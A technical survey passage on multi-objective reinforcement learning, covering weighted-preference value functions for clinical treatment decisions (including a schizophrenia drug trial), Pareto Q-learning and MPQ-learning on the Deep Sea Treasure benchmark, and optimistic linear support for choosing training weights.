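This list would be hard to guess in advance, especially the last policy, which takes the risk in only one direction. But the task is small, and Barrett and Narayanan give no run times for it. The algorithm also needs a limited number of states and the probability of every transition between them. In a clinical trial, those probabilities are unknown, and measurements such as symptom scores can take many values.

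### Value as a function of the trade-off

Lizotte and colleagues begin with two objectives, where one number is enough to describe the preference. They call it $\delta$ and use it as the weight on the second objective:

$$r(s,a,\delta) = (1-\delta)\, r_0(s,a) + \delta\, r_1(s,a)$$

The value of each action at the last stage is then a straight line in $\delta$. Their example has four actions:

| Action | Value vector | Weighted value | Best when $\delta$ is |
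|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | $0.8 - 0.6\delta$ | below 0.43 |
| B | (0.5, 0.6) | $0.5 + 0.1\delta$ | between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | (0.2, 0.7) | $0.2 + 0.5\delta$ | above 0.75 |
| D | (0.3, 0.4) | $0.3 + 0.1\delta$ | never |

Lines A and B cross where $0.3 = 0.7\delta$, at about 0.43, and lines B and C cross where $0.3 = 0.4\delta$, at 0.75. Line D is always 0.2 below line B. The value of the state is the highest line at each point. It is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight segments, which meet at points called knots. The computer needs to store only the knots and their values, here 0.80 at 0, 0.54 at 0.43, 0.58 at 0.75 and 0.70 at 1.

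A doctor can translate $\delta$ into an exchange rate, since one point of the second objective is worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ points of the first. At $\delta = 0.75$, the patient would give up three points of the first objective for one of the second. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, a poster by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy on the same work, uses such a rate in a recommendation. It advises a certain treatment for a patient who would trade up to seven points of symptom relief for one point of better functioning.

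Knots also make it easier to average over next states. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, the first state's value has interior knots at 0.43 and 0.75, and the second's has one at 0.25. Both values are straight lines between neighbouring knots, so their average is too. The algorithm therefore merges the two lists of knots and computes the average at each one, without forming the six pairwise plans. If each state had 50 segments, the pairwise method would build 2,500 candidates and then discard most of them, while the merged list would have about 100 knots. This comparison is a little unfair to Barrett and Narayanan, who wrote that faster ways of adding the sets exist for two and three objectives but didn't describe them.

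### Learning from patient records

With trial data, the algorithm estimates values by regression. At the last stage, it fits one linear regression per objective to predict the outcome from the patient's features and the treatment. The prediction for any $\delta$ is a weighted average of the two predictions. At earlier stages, the regression predicts each patient's immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best treatment at the next stage. The slope of this target changes at the values of $\delta$ where the patient's best next treatment changes. The algorithm collects these knots from all the patients, runs a regression at each one, and interpolates between them.

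Regression breaks a property on which convex hull value iteration depends. The highest of several straight lines is always convex, which means that it can bend upwards but not downwards. Averaging with probabilities preserves this, because probabilities are never negative. A regression also predicts with a weighted sum of the patients' values, but some of its weights can be negative. Suppose three patients have symptom scores of 0, 1 and 2, and we fit a straight line to their values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. The predicted value at a score of 0 is

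$$\tfrac{5}{6} v_1 + \tfrac{1}{3} v_2 - \tfrac{1}{6} v_3$$

If only the third patient's value bends upwards at some $\delta$, the prediction bends downwards there. No set of vectors can represent such a function as a maximum of weighted sums, but a list of knots and values can, because it can represent bends in either direction.

To check whether the computation was practical, Lizotte and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets modelled on a simplified version of STAR*D, a large trial of treatment sequences for depression. Each dataset had 1,290 patients, three stages and three possible treatments per stage.

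| Value function | Knots, median (range) | Worst-case bound | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage | 790 (687–910) | 3,870 | 3.26 s | 3.44 s |
| First stage | 3,160 (2,814–3,916) | about 15 million | 5.73 s | 6.55 s |

At the first stage, the worst-case bound on the number of knots is several thousand times the actual number. This is good evidence that the method can handle a trial of this size with two objectives. However, the bound still grows exponentially with the number of stages, and the test does not measure whether the recommended treatments would help patients.

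In 2012, Lizotte and colleagues extended the method to more objectives. With three objectives, the possible preferences form a triangle, and the value function is linear on smaller regions inside it. The algorithm divides the triangle into these regions with a standard geometric procedure, and the worst-case number of regions grows at the same rate as with two objectives. For four or more objectives, they give the principle but no detailed algorithm.

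### Treatments that are never best

The method can also identify treatments that are not the best choice under any weights. Lizotte and colleagues call such a treatment dominated if this holds for a given patient state, and globally dominated if it holds for every patient state. A dominated treatment may still be Pareto-optimal, like stash 4 in the maze, which no weights favour. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the results when deciding which drugs to keep available.

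With one patient measurement and two objectives, the algorithm can find treatments that are never best without checking every combination of patient state and preference, which is impossible when both vary continuously. If we plot the measurement against $\delta$, each treatment is best in certain regions of the plot. Two treatments tie along a hyperbola that always reaches the edge of the plot, so one treatment's region can't sit entirely inside another's. Any region that doesn't touch the edge must therefore have a corner where three treatments tie. The algorithm checks the edges and all three-way ties, and any treatment that is never best there is globally dominated. In an artificial example with ten treatments, it found three that were never best, and checking the ties took about 0.06 seconds. For more measurements or objectives, the proof depends on a conjecture that the paper doesn't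 prove.

### A decision aid for schizophrenia

The 2012 paper applies these methods to real data from CATIE, an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. In the first phase, most patients received one of five drugs at random: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Patients could stop taking their drug and enter a second phase, where the options depended on why they had stopped. If the first drug hadn't worked, they had a 50% chance of receiving clozapine, a more toxic drug that doctors usually use only as a last resort, and otherwise received olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine. If they had stopped because of side effects, they received one of the first-phase drugs other than perphenazine.

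Lizotte and colleagues scored the treatments on symptoms, body mass index and quality of life. They converted each outcome to a percentile among the patients at the start of the trial, with higher numbers always better. They first analysed symptoms against body mass index and then added quality of life. They used the severity of symptoms on entering each phase as the patient state.

| Patients | Symptoms matter most | Weight matters most | Never best, two outcomes | Never best, three outcomes |
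|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the trial | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine | None |
| First drug didn't work | Clozapine | One of the other three drugs | None | None |
| First drug had bad side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are mild | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine | Quetiapine |

For patients whose first drug hadn't worked, clozapine was the best choice except for those who strongly preferred to control their weight. The analysis grouped the other three drugs together because few patients were in this part of the trial. For patients who had stopped the first drug because of side effects, risperidone was a compromise if they had intermediate preferences. The weight results agree with earlier research on weight gain on these drugs.

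Adding quality of life as a third outcome changed little except which drugs the analysis ruled out at the start of the trial. For a fixed weight on body mass index, it usually made no difference how patients divided the remaining weight between symptoms and quality of life, probably because relieving symptoms also improves daily life. But perphenazine and quetiapine were never best for any patient when the analysis used two outcomes, while every drug was best for some combination of patient and preference when it used three. Whether a treatment is dominated therefore depends on which outcomes the analysis includes. A hospital that had used the two-outcome analysis to choose its stock would have dropped drugs that some patients might reasonably want.

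The scale of the outcomes also affects how the results look. Both outcomes are measured in percentiles, so $\delta = 0.5$ means that one percentile of weight is worth one percentile of symptoms. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the weight score by 50, the order of the drugs stayed the same, but the range of preferences that favoured olanzapine and risperidone shrank to a small interval near zero. A patient looking at that chart could easily conclude that ziprasidone was almost always right. An analyst who tried only a few evenly spaced values of $\delta$ might miss risperidone, but the exact method still finds it.

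A more serious limitation is that the decision aid doesn't correct for missing data and gives no measure of uncertainty, so its sharp boundaries look much more certain than they are. A related analysis, *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012), compared olanzapine with the other three drugs in 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. For a typical patient, its estimates imply that olanzapine improves symptoms by 6.5 percentiles, with a standard error of 3.4, and worsens weight by 8.0. The patient should prefer olanzapine if $\delta$ is below 0.45. But if the true effect on symptoms were one standard error lower or higher, that boundary would move to 0.28 or 0.55.

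### Recommending several treatments

Laber and colleagues dispense with weights. They ask clinicians how large a difference in each outcome has to be before it would justify changing a patient's treatment, all else being equal. Call these thresholds $\Delta_Y$ and $\Delta_Z$, and let $r_Y$ and $r_Z$ be the expected advantages of one treatment over another. The rule recommends only the first treatment if

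$$(r_Y \ge \Delta_Y \ \text{and}\ r_Z > -\Delta_Z) \quad \text{or} \quad (r_Z \ge \Delta_Z \ \text{and}\ r_Y > -\Delta_Y)$$

The rule recommends a single treatment only if it is meaningfully better in one outcome and not meaningfully worse in the other. Otherwise, it recommends both and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. With thresholds of five percentiles, it recommended both olanzapine and its alternatives to every CATIE patient who had stopped because of side effects. For patients whose first drug hadn't worked, it recommended only clozapine to most, and both options to the roughly one quarter with the healthiest weight. This second result is based on only 56 patients.

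In simulations, Laber and colleagues compared their rule with policies trained on one fixed weighting of the outcomes. When many patients faced a real conflict between outcomes, even a slightly wrong weighting could do almost as badly as a doctor who always picked the worse of the treatments their rule recommended. Their rule did well, assuming doctors pick the better treatment three times out of four. This is an argument against training a single policy, and Lizotte's earlier method also avoids doing so.

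Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, criticise that earlier method more directly. They object that it assumes a patient keeps the same weights throughout, although someone who has just experienced a drug's side effects may well change their mind. The method also discards moderate treatments that many patients might prefer, because no weights select them, as with stash 4 in the maze.

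Their new algorithm keeps a set of acceptable treatments for each patient state, and the analyst can choose the rule for dropping treatments. The value of a first drug now depends on which of the acceptable drugs the doctor gives later, so the algorithm has to consider many possible later policies. For the patients with side effects, there were more than $10^{124}$ ways to choose. Lizotte and Laber kept only the policies that a linear regression could have produced, which left 1,213. They then compared several rules on the five drugs of the first phase:

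| Reason for dropping a drug | Average number of drugs left | States in which at least one drug is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed weights make it best | 2.26 | 100% |
| Another drug Pareto-dominates it | 4.14 | 68% |
| Another drug is better by a meaningful margin | 4.30 | 55% |
| The same, but the drug must hold up under every later policy | 2.56 | 100% |

The meaningful margin was 2.5 percentiles. Laber and colleagues' rule for applying such a margin can give odd results with more than two treatments. Suppose the treatments are worth (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6), and differences of up to 0.5 don't matter. The first eliminates the second, and the second eliminates the third, but the first doesn't eliminate the third. So the third treatment is acceptable when the first is the only alternative, but not when the second is also available. Lizotte and Laber's stricter version requires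 the eliminating treatment to be at least as good in every outcome. For the third row of the table, they also removed drugs that offered a negligible gain in one outcome and a meaningful loss in the other.

Lizotte and Laber argue that of two acceptable rules, the one that leaves more choice is preferable. That is reasonable when a doctor has information that the trial didn't record, such as an allergy. But a system that approves four drugs out of five excludes only one, and the patient still has to weigh symptoms against side effects. The older charts are more helpful here if the patient's preferences are roughly linear and stable. The conservative rule in the last row guarantees more but leaves only slightly more choice than fixed weights do.

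Much of the research on treatment policies still aims to find a single policy. According to *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026), the field has largely concentrated on finding the policy with the best average outcome if everyone followed it. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes side effects into account, but it learns one policy that maximises the benefit while keeping the risk below a fixed limit at each stage. This suits cases where doctors agree on how much risk is acceptable. A patient who would accept more or less risk would need a new analysis with a different limit.

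## Deep Sea Treasure: learning a whole Pareto front in a table

Weight-based methods leave out stash 4 in the maze and can leave out moderate drugs that some patients would want. Pareto Q-learning keeps such policies because it learns the whole Pareto front by trial and error. Researchers usually test it and similar algorithms on a small game called Deep Sea Treasure.

A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid with 10 rows and 11 columns, and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, with larger ones farther away. Every step costs 1 on the time objective. The run ends when the submarine reaches a treasure, or after 1,000 steps. Nothing in the game is random, so the best way to get any treasure is a shortest route to it. This gives ten Pareto-optimal policies:

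| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

A weighted sum can select only the first and the last. With a weight of $w$ on treasure and $1-w$ on time, the first scores $2w-1$ and the last scores $143w-19$. These scores are equal when $w$ is about 0.128. Both are then −0.74, while the treasure worth 50 scores −5.8.

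The shape of the front explains the gap. Going for the treasure worth 50 instead of the nearest one takes 13 more steps and brings 49 more treasure, or 3.8 per step. Going for the largest treasure instead of the 50 takes 5 more steps and brings 74 more treasure, or 14.8 per step. Under a linear utility, if the first 13 extra steps are worth taking, so are the next 5, so the treasure worth 50 is never the best choice.

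If the submarine had air for only 15 steps, a user would choose the policy that collects 50 treasure in 14 steps, because 50 is the most it could bring back in time. A mixture of the two extreme policies can also average 14 steps while averaging about 90 treasure, but it misses the deadline in 72% of runs.

Researchers have often changed the game, so results on "Deep Sea Treasure" aren't always comparable. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a new map because the original has only two policies in its convex coverage set. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists both the original treasures and a set worth 0.7 to 23.7 that makes the front convex.

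The game is also tiny. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, count 60 cells that the submarine can reach, so a table for all states and actions needs only about 240 entries. They consider this a strong reason to test neural networks on harder problems, and propose a version with fuel as a third objective and up to 355,740 combinations of state and action. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) still calls the original a standard benchmark. One advantage is that its exact front is easy to work out, so it is obvious when an algorithm has missed part of it.

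### Storing sets of vectors

Pareto Q-learning extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm for tasks with one reward. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated return $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what the agent has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

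Over many visits, this averages out random variation, so the agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities that value iteration requires.

With a reward vector, each table entry has to hold a set of vectors, and it is no longer clear which old vector to average with which new one. If an entry holds two vectors and the next state has two, combining every old vector with every new one gives four, and the number soon becomes unmanageable. The algorithm could label the vectors that belong together, but the labels stop matching as soon as the next state gains a vector or loses a dominated one, and both happen constantly early in training.

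Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, solve this by never averaging the sets. For each state and action, they store the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$ and, separately, a set $ND(s,a)$ of future returns. The algorithm adds the two whenever it needs the full returns:

$$Q(s,a) = \big\{\, \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{v} \;:\; \mathbf{v} \in ND(s,a) \,\big\}$$

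Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the best-looking set, and sometimes a random one.
2. It observes a reward vector and the next state.
3. It collects the vectors of all actions in the next state and removes the dominated ones. The rest replace the old $ND(s,a)$.
4. It updates the average $\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$ with the new reward.

When the submarine first reaches the largest treasure, the entry for its last move becomes (−1, 124), with time written first. The next time it passes through the previous cell, the entry there becomes (−2, 124), and so on back to the start. Convex hull value iteration also passes sets backwards, but it would prune the vector for the treasure worth 50, whereas Pareto Q-learning removes only dominated vectors. If transitions are random, Pareto Q-learning keeps a separate average and set for each next state and combines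 them according to how often each state has occurred.

The agent needs to score each action's set of vectors to find the set that looks best. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three ways to do this. The first uses the set's hypervolume. The second counts the vectors in the set that no other action's vector dominates. The third only checks whether the set has at least one such vector, and the agent chooses at random among the actions whose sets do.

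The three scores differ greatly at the start of the game, even after learning is complete. One move leads straight to the nearest treasure, while another leads towards the other nine. With a reference point of (−25, 0), the first move has a hypervolume of 24 and a count of 1, while the second has a hypervolume of 1,153 and a count of 9. Hypervolume and count therefore heavily favour the second move, but the third score treats both moves equally.

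### How much of the front it finds

Van Moffaert and Nowé compared their algorithm on the original Deep Sea Treasure with three methods that learn one policy per run, and they gave each of those methods ten runs. They averaged all results over 50 repetitions. The complete front has a hypervolume of 1,155 relative to the reference point (−25, 0).

The first baseline used ten evenly spaced weightings. From iteration 200 it found only the two extreme policies, and finer spacing would not have helped. Van Moffaert and Nowé report a hypervolume of 768 for it, but the two points give 762. Adding their rectangles without subtracting the overlap gives 768. The second baseline minimised the largest weighted distance to an ideal point. This can favour points in a dent in the front, but Q-learning is not guaranteed to find them this way. It reached a hypervolume of 957. The third chose actions by hypervolume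 and scored slightly lower than the first.

Pareto Q-learning started more slowly because nothing directed its runs towards particular parts of the front. It eventually overtook the baselines with each of the three scores, and found all ten policies with the third. The linear baseline found only two of the ten policies but still reached about two thirds of the maximum hypervolume, so hypervolume alone would understate its failure.

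The third score also did best in a second game, in which 5% of moves went in a random direction. The hypervolume and counting scores kept ranking some equally Pareto-optimal actions above others, so the agent neglected the lower-ranked ones and stopped updating their estimates. In a deterministic three-objective variant of the treasure game, all three scores performed almost identically.

Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that their algorithm converges but don't prove it. The tables also limit the algorithm to small tasks. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) later recovered all ten points with a neural network.

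### Following the policy that the user chose

After training, the user picks one of the vectors at the start state, and the agent must follow a policy that achieves it. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest value in each state, but here several policies may begin with the same action.

d’Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, give an example with two policies that return (4, 1) and (1, 4). Both begin by moving right. In the next cell, one continues right and the other turns down, and both actions are Pareto-optimal there. If the user chose (4, 1), the cell alone doesn't tell the agent which way to go.

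An agent that chooses any locally optimal action in each state can end up with a return that is not on the Pareto front. Suppose it can take (2, 3) immediately or move on, for no reward, to a state that offers (4, 1) or (1, 2). From the start, the Pareto-optimal returns are (2, 3) and (4, 1). Moving on is reasonable because it can lead to (4, 1), and in the second state neither option dominates the other. But if the agent then takes (1, 2), it does worse in both objectives than if it had taken (2, 3).

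Van Moffaert and Nowé have the agent subtract the reward it expects at each step from the return it is aiming for. In d'Almeida and Mossé's example, suppose the shared first step gives a reward of (1, 1). An agent aiming for (4, 1) then needs another (3, 0), so it takes the action whose set contains that vector. With discounting, it also divides the remainder by $\gamma$. If transitions are random or the estimates haven't converged, there may be no exact match, and the agent takes the closest vector. It could then easily confuse two policies with similar returns.

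MPQ-learning instead stores explicit links between vectors (Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz, 2017, *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). Each vector has an index for every next state that the agent has seen its action lead to, and the index identifies the vector in that state that continues the same policy. The agent in the example would look up the index stored with (4, 1) and find the action to the right, with no arithmetic. A broken link means that training isn't finished, and the agent then has to choose again from the vectors in its current state.

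The links also determine which vectors to average during training, so MPQ-learning can apply the Q-learning update to whole returns. However, each action needs a vector for every combination of continuations.

Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues tested MPQ-learning on four versions of Deep Sea Treasure, with 100 agents per method. The alternative ran ordinary Q-learning repeatedly, choosing new weights from the solutions it had already found. The table gives the average number of training steps each method took to find every solution within its reach:

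| Version | Pareto-optimal solutions | Within reach of weighted sums | Steps, weighted sums | Steps, MPQ-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 1.07 million | 1.26 million |
| Second | 8 | 3 | 14.8 million | 23.9 million |
| Third | 10 | 5 | 5.9 million | 4.6 million |
| Fourth | 10 | 10 | 15.6 million | 6.3 million |

On the original map, MPQ-learning found ten solutions while the other method found two, and it took 17% more training. On the fourth map, both methods found the same ten solutions, but MPQ-learning needed less than half as many steps. So learning the whole front can take less training even for users with linear utilities, at least if weights can be used to find most of the front. But a million steps is a lot for a game with 240 table entries.

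### Policies that change over time

A stationary policy always treats the same state in the same way. D. J. White proved in 1982 that policies whose actions vary with time can dominate the best deterministic stationary ones, and the earlier example of alternating between rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3) comes from him. Such policies need some memory. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) recommends them where random choices are unwelcome.

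Allowing them can make the sets grow exponentially. Suppose White's agent has $n$ steps left, uses only those two actions and discounts by 0.9. The returns on the two objectives add up to the same total for every sequence of actions, so no sequence dominates another, and all $2^n$ sequences give different returns. With 20 steps, a single state has over a million Pareto-optimal vectors. If the agent continued forever, the steps after those 20 would still account for 12% of the total discounted reward.

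White thought that a moderate number of updates would give acceptable approximations, but Roijers and colleagues consider his method feasible only for small tasks. They describe a remedy by Wiering and De Jong, whose algorithm removes policies that can't be made to take the same action on every visit to a state. This keeps the sets small by excluding the alternating policies, which some users wouldn't want anyway. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025), which plans maintenance for machines, considers only deterministic stationary policies, partly because engineers might distrust random decisions.

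Deep Sea Treasure doesn't test any of this, because a shortest route never visits a cell twice. Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues confirm that no time-varying policies appeared at any point in their runs.

White's equations, which Pareto Q-learning builds on, also contain an error. They compute the Pareto front of each state from the fronts of the next states, choosing a continuation for each next state separately. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, tested them on a task with two states, two actions and three decisions. A search through all 64 policies found six Pareto-optimal returns from the first state, but the equations gave thirteen. One of the extra vectors was (30.0, −7.8), which no policy achieves.

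The extra vectors arise when two paths meet again in the same state. The equations may use a different continuation for each path, but a policy that depends only on the state and the time must continue the same way after both. Mifrani proves that the equations do hold if transitions aren't random, as in Deep Sea Treasure, or if policies can depend on earlier states. An agent that follows MPQ-learning's links has this memory, since the link it is following depends on the states it has visited.

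Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) study the same question in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, for tasks that never end and policies that may choose at random. They show that equations of this kind hold for whole policies, each represented by its values from every starting state. They also warn that picking an achievable vector separately for each state can give a combination that no single policy produces. The achievable vectors of each individual state still follow their own recursion, because random choices can make up for the policies' lack of memory.

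### Tasks without an end

Pareto Q-learning and MPQ-learning need tasks that end. If an agent can repeat a loop that gives a positive reward, its undiscounted return grows forever and the estimates never converge. Discounting would fix this, but d'Almeida and Mossé object that it favours early rewards and so can change which policies are on the front. They instead limit the length of each stored path and divide its return by that length. After completing one path, the agent starts another that brings its total closer to the trade-off the user asked for.

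A labelling scheme builds on MPQ-learning's links. It gives each stored vector a label and uses a second table to look up the next action and label for each transition. If a policy passes through the same cell three times and takes a different action each time, the agent can use the labels to determine which visit it is on.

In tasks like these, the agent may delete a good policy because another policy wrongly appears to dominate it. D'Almeida and Mossé identify three causes of this false domination.

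The first problem is comparing paths of different lengths. Five steps with a reward of (1, 1) each add up to (5, 5), which dominates the (4, 4) from two steps with a reward of (2, 2) each, although the shorter path gives twice as much reward per step. Treating length as an extra objective during training solves this, because it keeps the shorter path until a fair comparison is possible.

The second is comparing estimates that have converged to different degrees. In a worked example by Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues, the agent receives (1000, 2000) but records (100, 200), because its learning rate is 0.1 and its estimate started at zero. A mediocre action that the agent has tried many times could easily dominate this estimate. D'Almeida and Mossé return to Pareto Q-learning's solution of storing the average immediate reward separately, so a single visit is enough to record the full amount.

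The third is failing to recognise a loop. A loop can yield reward forever, but if the agent counts only one round, a longer path that ends may look better. Loops are hard to detect because a path that reaches a familiar cell may just be joining another path. The algorithm gives each stretch of path its own label and records which stretches make up each path. If the two labels match, or if the shorter path is the tail of the longer one, the agent has found a loop. It then passes the loop's return and length back to the paths that lead into it. Detecting loops matters most for stationary policies, which must repeat themselves once they return to a state.

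To test these remedies, d’Almeida and Mossé removed the ending from Deep Sea Treasure, so that the submarine goes back to the start after each treasure. They trained agents for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| None, time-varying policies | Finds the full front |
| None, stationary policies only | Finds only the convex part |
| Agent takes any locally Pareto-optimal action | Many dominated outcomes |
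| No length objective | No visible difference |
| Immediate rewards not stored separately | Some instability, clearly lower hypervolume |
| No cycle detection, stationary policies | Hypervolume close to zero |

Cycle detection and separate reward storage clearly help here. The experiment provides little evidence about the length objective, since the game's time penalty already measures length. D’Almeida and Mossé also never run the original MPQ-learning algorithm, and instead use the version without separate reward storage as an optimistic stand-in.

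The choice of game weakens the evidence further. They chose Deep Sea Treasure for its non-convex front, but the best return they report, 8.2 treasure in three steps, uses a value from the convex version. They write that no other return has as high an average reward, which is why allowing paths longer than five steps brought no improvement. Their endless version therefore has almost no trade-off to learn for a user who cares about reward per step.

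## Choosing which preferences to train on

Pareto Q-learning and similar algorithms learn a whole front in a single run. If all users have linear utilities, a designer can instead run an ordinary single-objective learner once for each choice of weights. But there are infinitely many possible weights and each run may take hours, so the designer has to choose which weights to train on.

An early approach was to train on preferences as the user supplies them. *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) considers an agent whose weights change over time. The agent stores a few policies along with their separate values for each objective. When new weights arrive, it computes the weighted sum for every stored policy, picks the best one and continues training from there. It stores the result only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. A few policies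 can be enough because one policy is usually optimal for a whole range of weights. In the maze example, three routes are enough for all guinea pigs with linear utilities. Natarajan and Tadepalli confirmed this on a network routing task and a version of Buridan's ass, in which a donkey stands between two piles of food.

Their method uses tables, and *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as infeasible for tasks that need neural networks or other approximations. The method also requires someone to tell the agent the current weights. *Learning What Matters Now* (2026) instead trains an agent to infer the weights from the reward vectors it receives. This agent performed better than agents with fixed weights after sudden changes in the objectives.

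With on-demand learning, a user with unusual preferences may have to wait for more training. A designer who wants to finish training beforehand needs a way to choose the weights.

### Why evenly spaced weights waste effort

Evenly spaced weights can miss some policies and learn others repeatedly. In the maze, training with hay weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would find only the routes to stashes 1 and 2, because the route to stash 3 is best only for weights between 0.4 and 0.6. A finer grid would find it, but most of the extra runs would relearn routes already found. On the original Deep Sea Treasure map, the policy that fetches the largest treasure is best whenever the weight on treasure is above 0.128, so eight of ten runs with evenly spaced weights would learn that same policy.

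Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar imbalance on a version of the game with a convex front. One policy was best over a large part of the weight range, and the others only in narrow intervals. They propose a tree search that trains at both ends of the range and, if the two policies have different returns, trains at the midpoint and repeats the process on each half. The search can skip an interval if one policy is best at both ends. That policy is also best everywhere in between, because each policy's weighted sum there is an average of its weighted sums at the ends.

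This saves many runs, but the search has no natural stopping point. In the maze, it finds all three routes with its first three runs, at 0, 1 and 0.5. It then keeps halving the intervals around 0.4 and 0.6, where the best route changes, but can never rule out another policy in the remaining gaps. Each split also takes more runs as the number of objectives grows, from one run with two objectives to five with three and 19 with four.

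### Testing only the corners

Optimistic linear support, by Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, can establish that nothing is missing. Given a set $S$ of known policies, the highest utility available to a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$V_S(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\pi \in S} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

With two objectives, each policy's value is a straight line when plotted against the weight on one objective. The best value at each weight lies on the highest line, so it is a convex function of the weight, as in Lizotte and colleagues' analysis of drug trials. The corner weights are the points where the highest line changes, plus the two ends of the range.

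Only the corners need testing, because the largest gap between $V_S$ and the best value any policy could achieve, $V^*(\mathbf{w})$, is always at a corner. Like $V_S$, $V^*$ is a maximum of straight lines and therefore convex. Between two neighbouring corners, a single known policy is the best in the set, so $V_S$ is a straight line there. Subtracting that line from $V^*$ leaves a convex function, which must be highest at one end of the interval. Cheng showed in 1988 that the same holds for a different planning problem.

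A corner may not even be worth a run. After a run at some weights, the designer knows $V^*$ there exactly, provided the learner finds an optimal policy. Between two tested weights, a convex function can't rise above the straight line that joins its values, and this puts a ceiling on what a new policy could achieve. With more objectives, a linear program computes the ceiling by looking for the best hypothetical value vector $\mathbf{v}$ that is consistent with the results so far:

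$$\bar{V}(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\mathbf{v}}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v} \le V^*(\mathbf{w}_i) \ \text{ for every tested } \mathbf{w}_i$$

The possible gain at a corner is $\bar{V}(\mathbf{w}) - V_S(\mathbf{w})$. The algorithm starts with the extreme weights and then always tests the corner with the largest possible gain. (Roijers and colleagues divide the gain by the ceiling, which doesn't affect the order here.) In the maze, with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4), the search goes like this:

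| Run | Hay weight | Best known utility | Ceiling | Possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | – | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.08 | Nothing better |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.08 | Nothing better |

After two runs, the known policies tie at a hay weight of 0.5, where each is worth 0.5. The best utility is 1 at both ends, so the ceiling at weight 0.5 is also 1. The third run finds stash 3, whose line crosses the other two at weights 0.4 and 0.6. The ceiling at weight 0.6 is now on the straight line from a value of 0.6 at weight 0.5 to a value of 1 at weight 1. Weight 0.6 is a fifth of the way along, so the ceiling there is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68.

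The last two runs find no better policy, which proves that the set is complete. The algorithm never has to learn the route to stash 4. A designer willing to accept a utility loss of 0.08 could stop after three runs, knowing that no guinea pig would lose more.

With two objectives, finding a complete set of $n$ policies takes at most $2n-1$ runs, because $n$ runs find the policies and the rest confirm the corners between them. With three objectives, there are about twice as many corners as policies, and the number of corners rises steeply as more objectives are added.

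Roijers and colleagues developed the method for teams of agents that make a joint decision. In one test, a mining company sends a van of workers from each village to a nearby mine every morning, and wants a plan for every possible ratio of gold to silver prices. The algorithm took an average of 218 seconds to compute an exact set of plans for 1,000 villages. Accepting a loss of up to 0.1% cut the time for 420 villages from 22 seconds to 1.1 seconds.

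On randomly generated problems with 110 agents and two objectives, the complete set had 44.5 policies on average, but 5.5 were enough to get within 1% of the best utility for every user. Most of the policies in a large coverage set may therefore add little utility for any user. This is less true with more objectives. In problems with 25 agents, accepting a loss of up to 10% shrank the set from 10.6 policies to 3.0 with two objectives, but only from 295.1 to 221.7 with four. With five objectives, even the approximate method was slower than an inner-loop method that computed the set in one pass.

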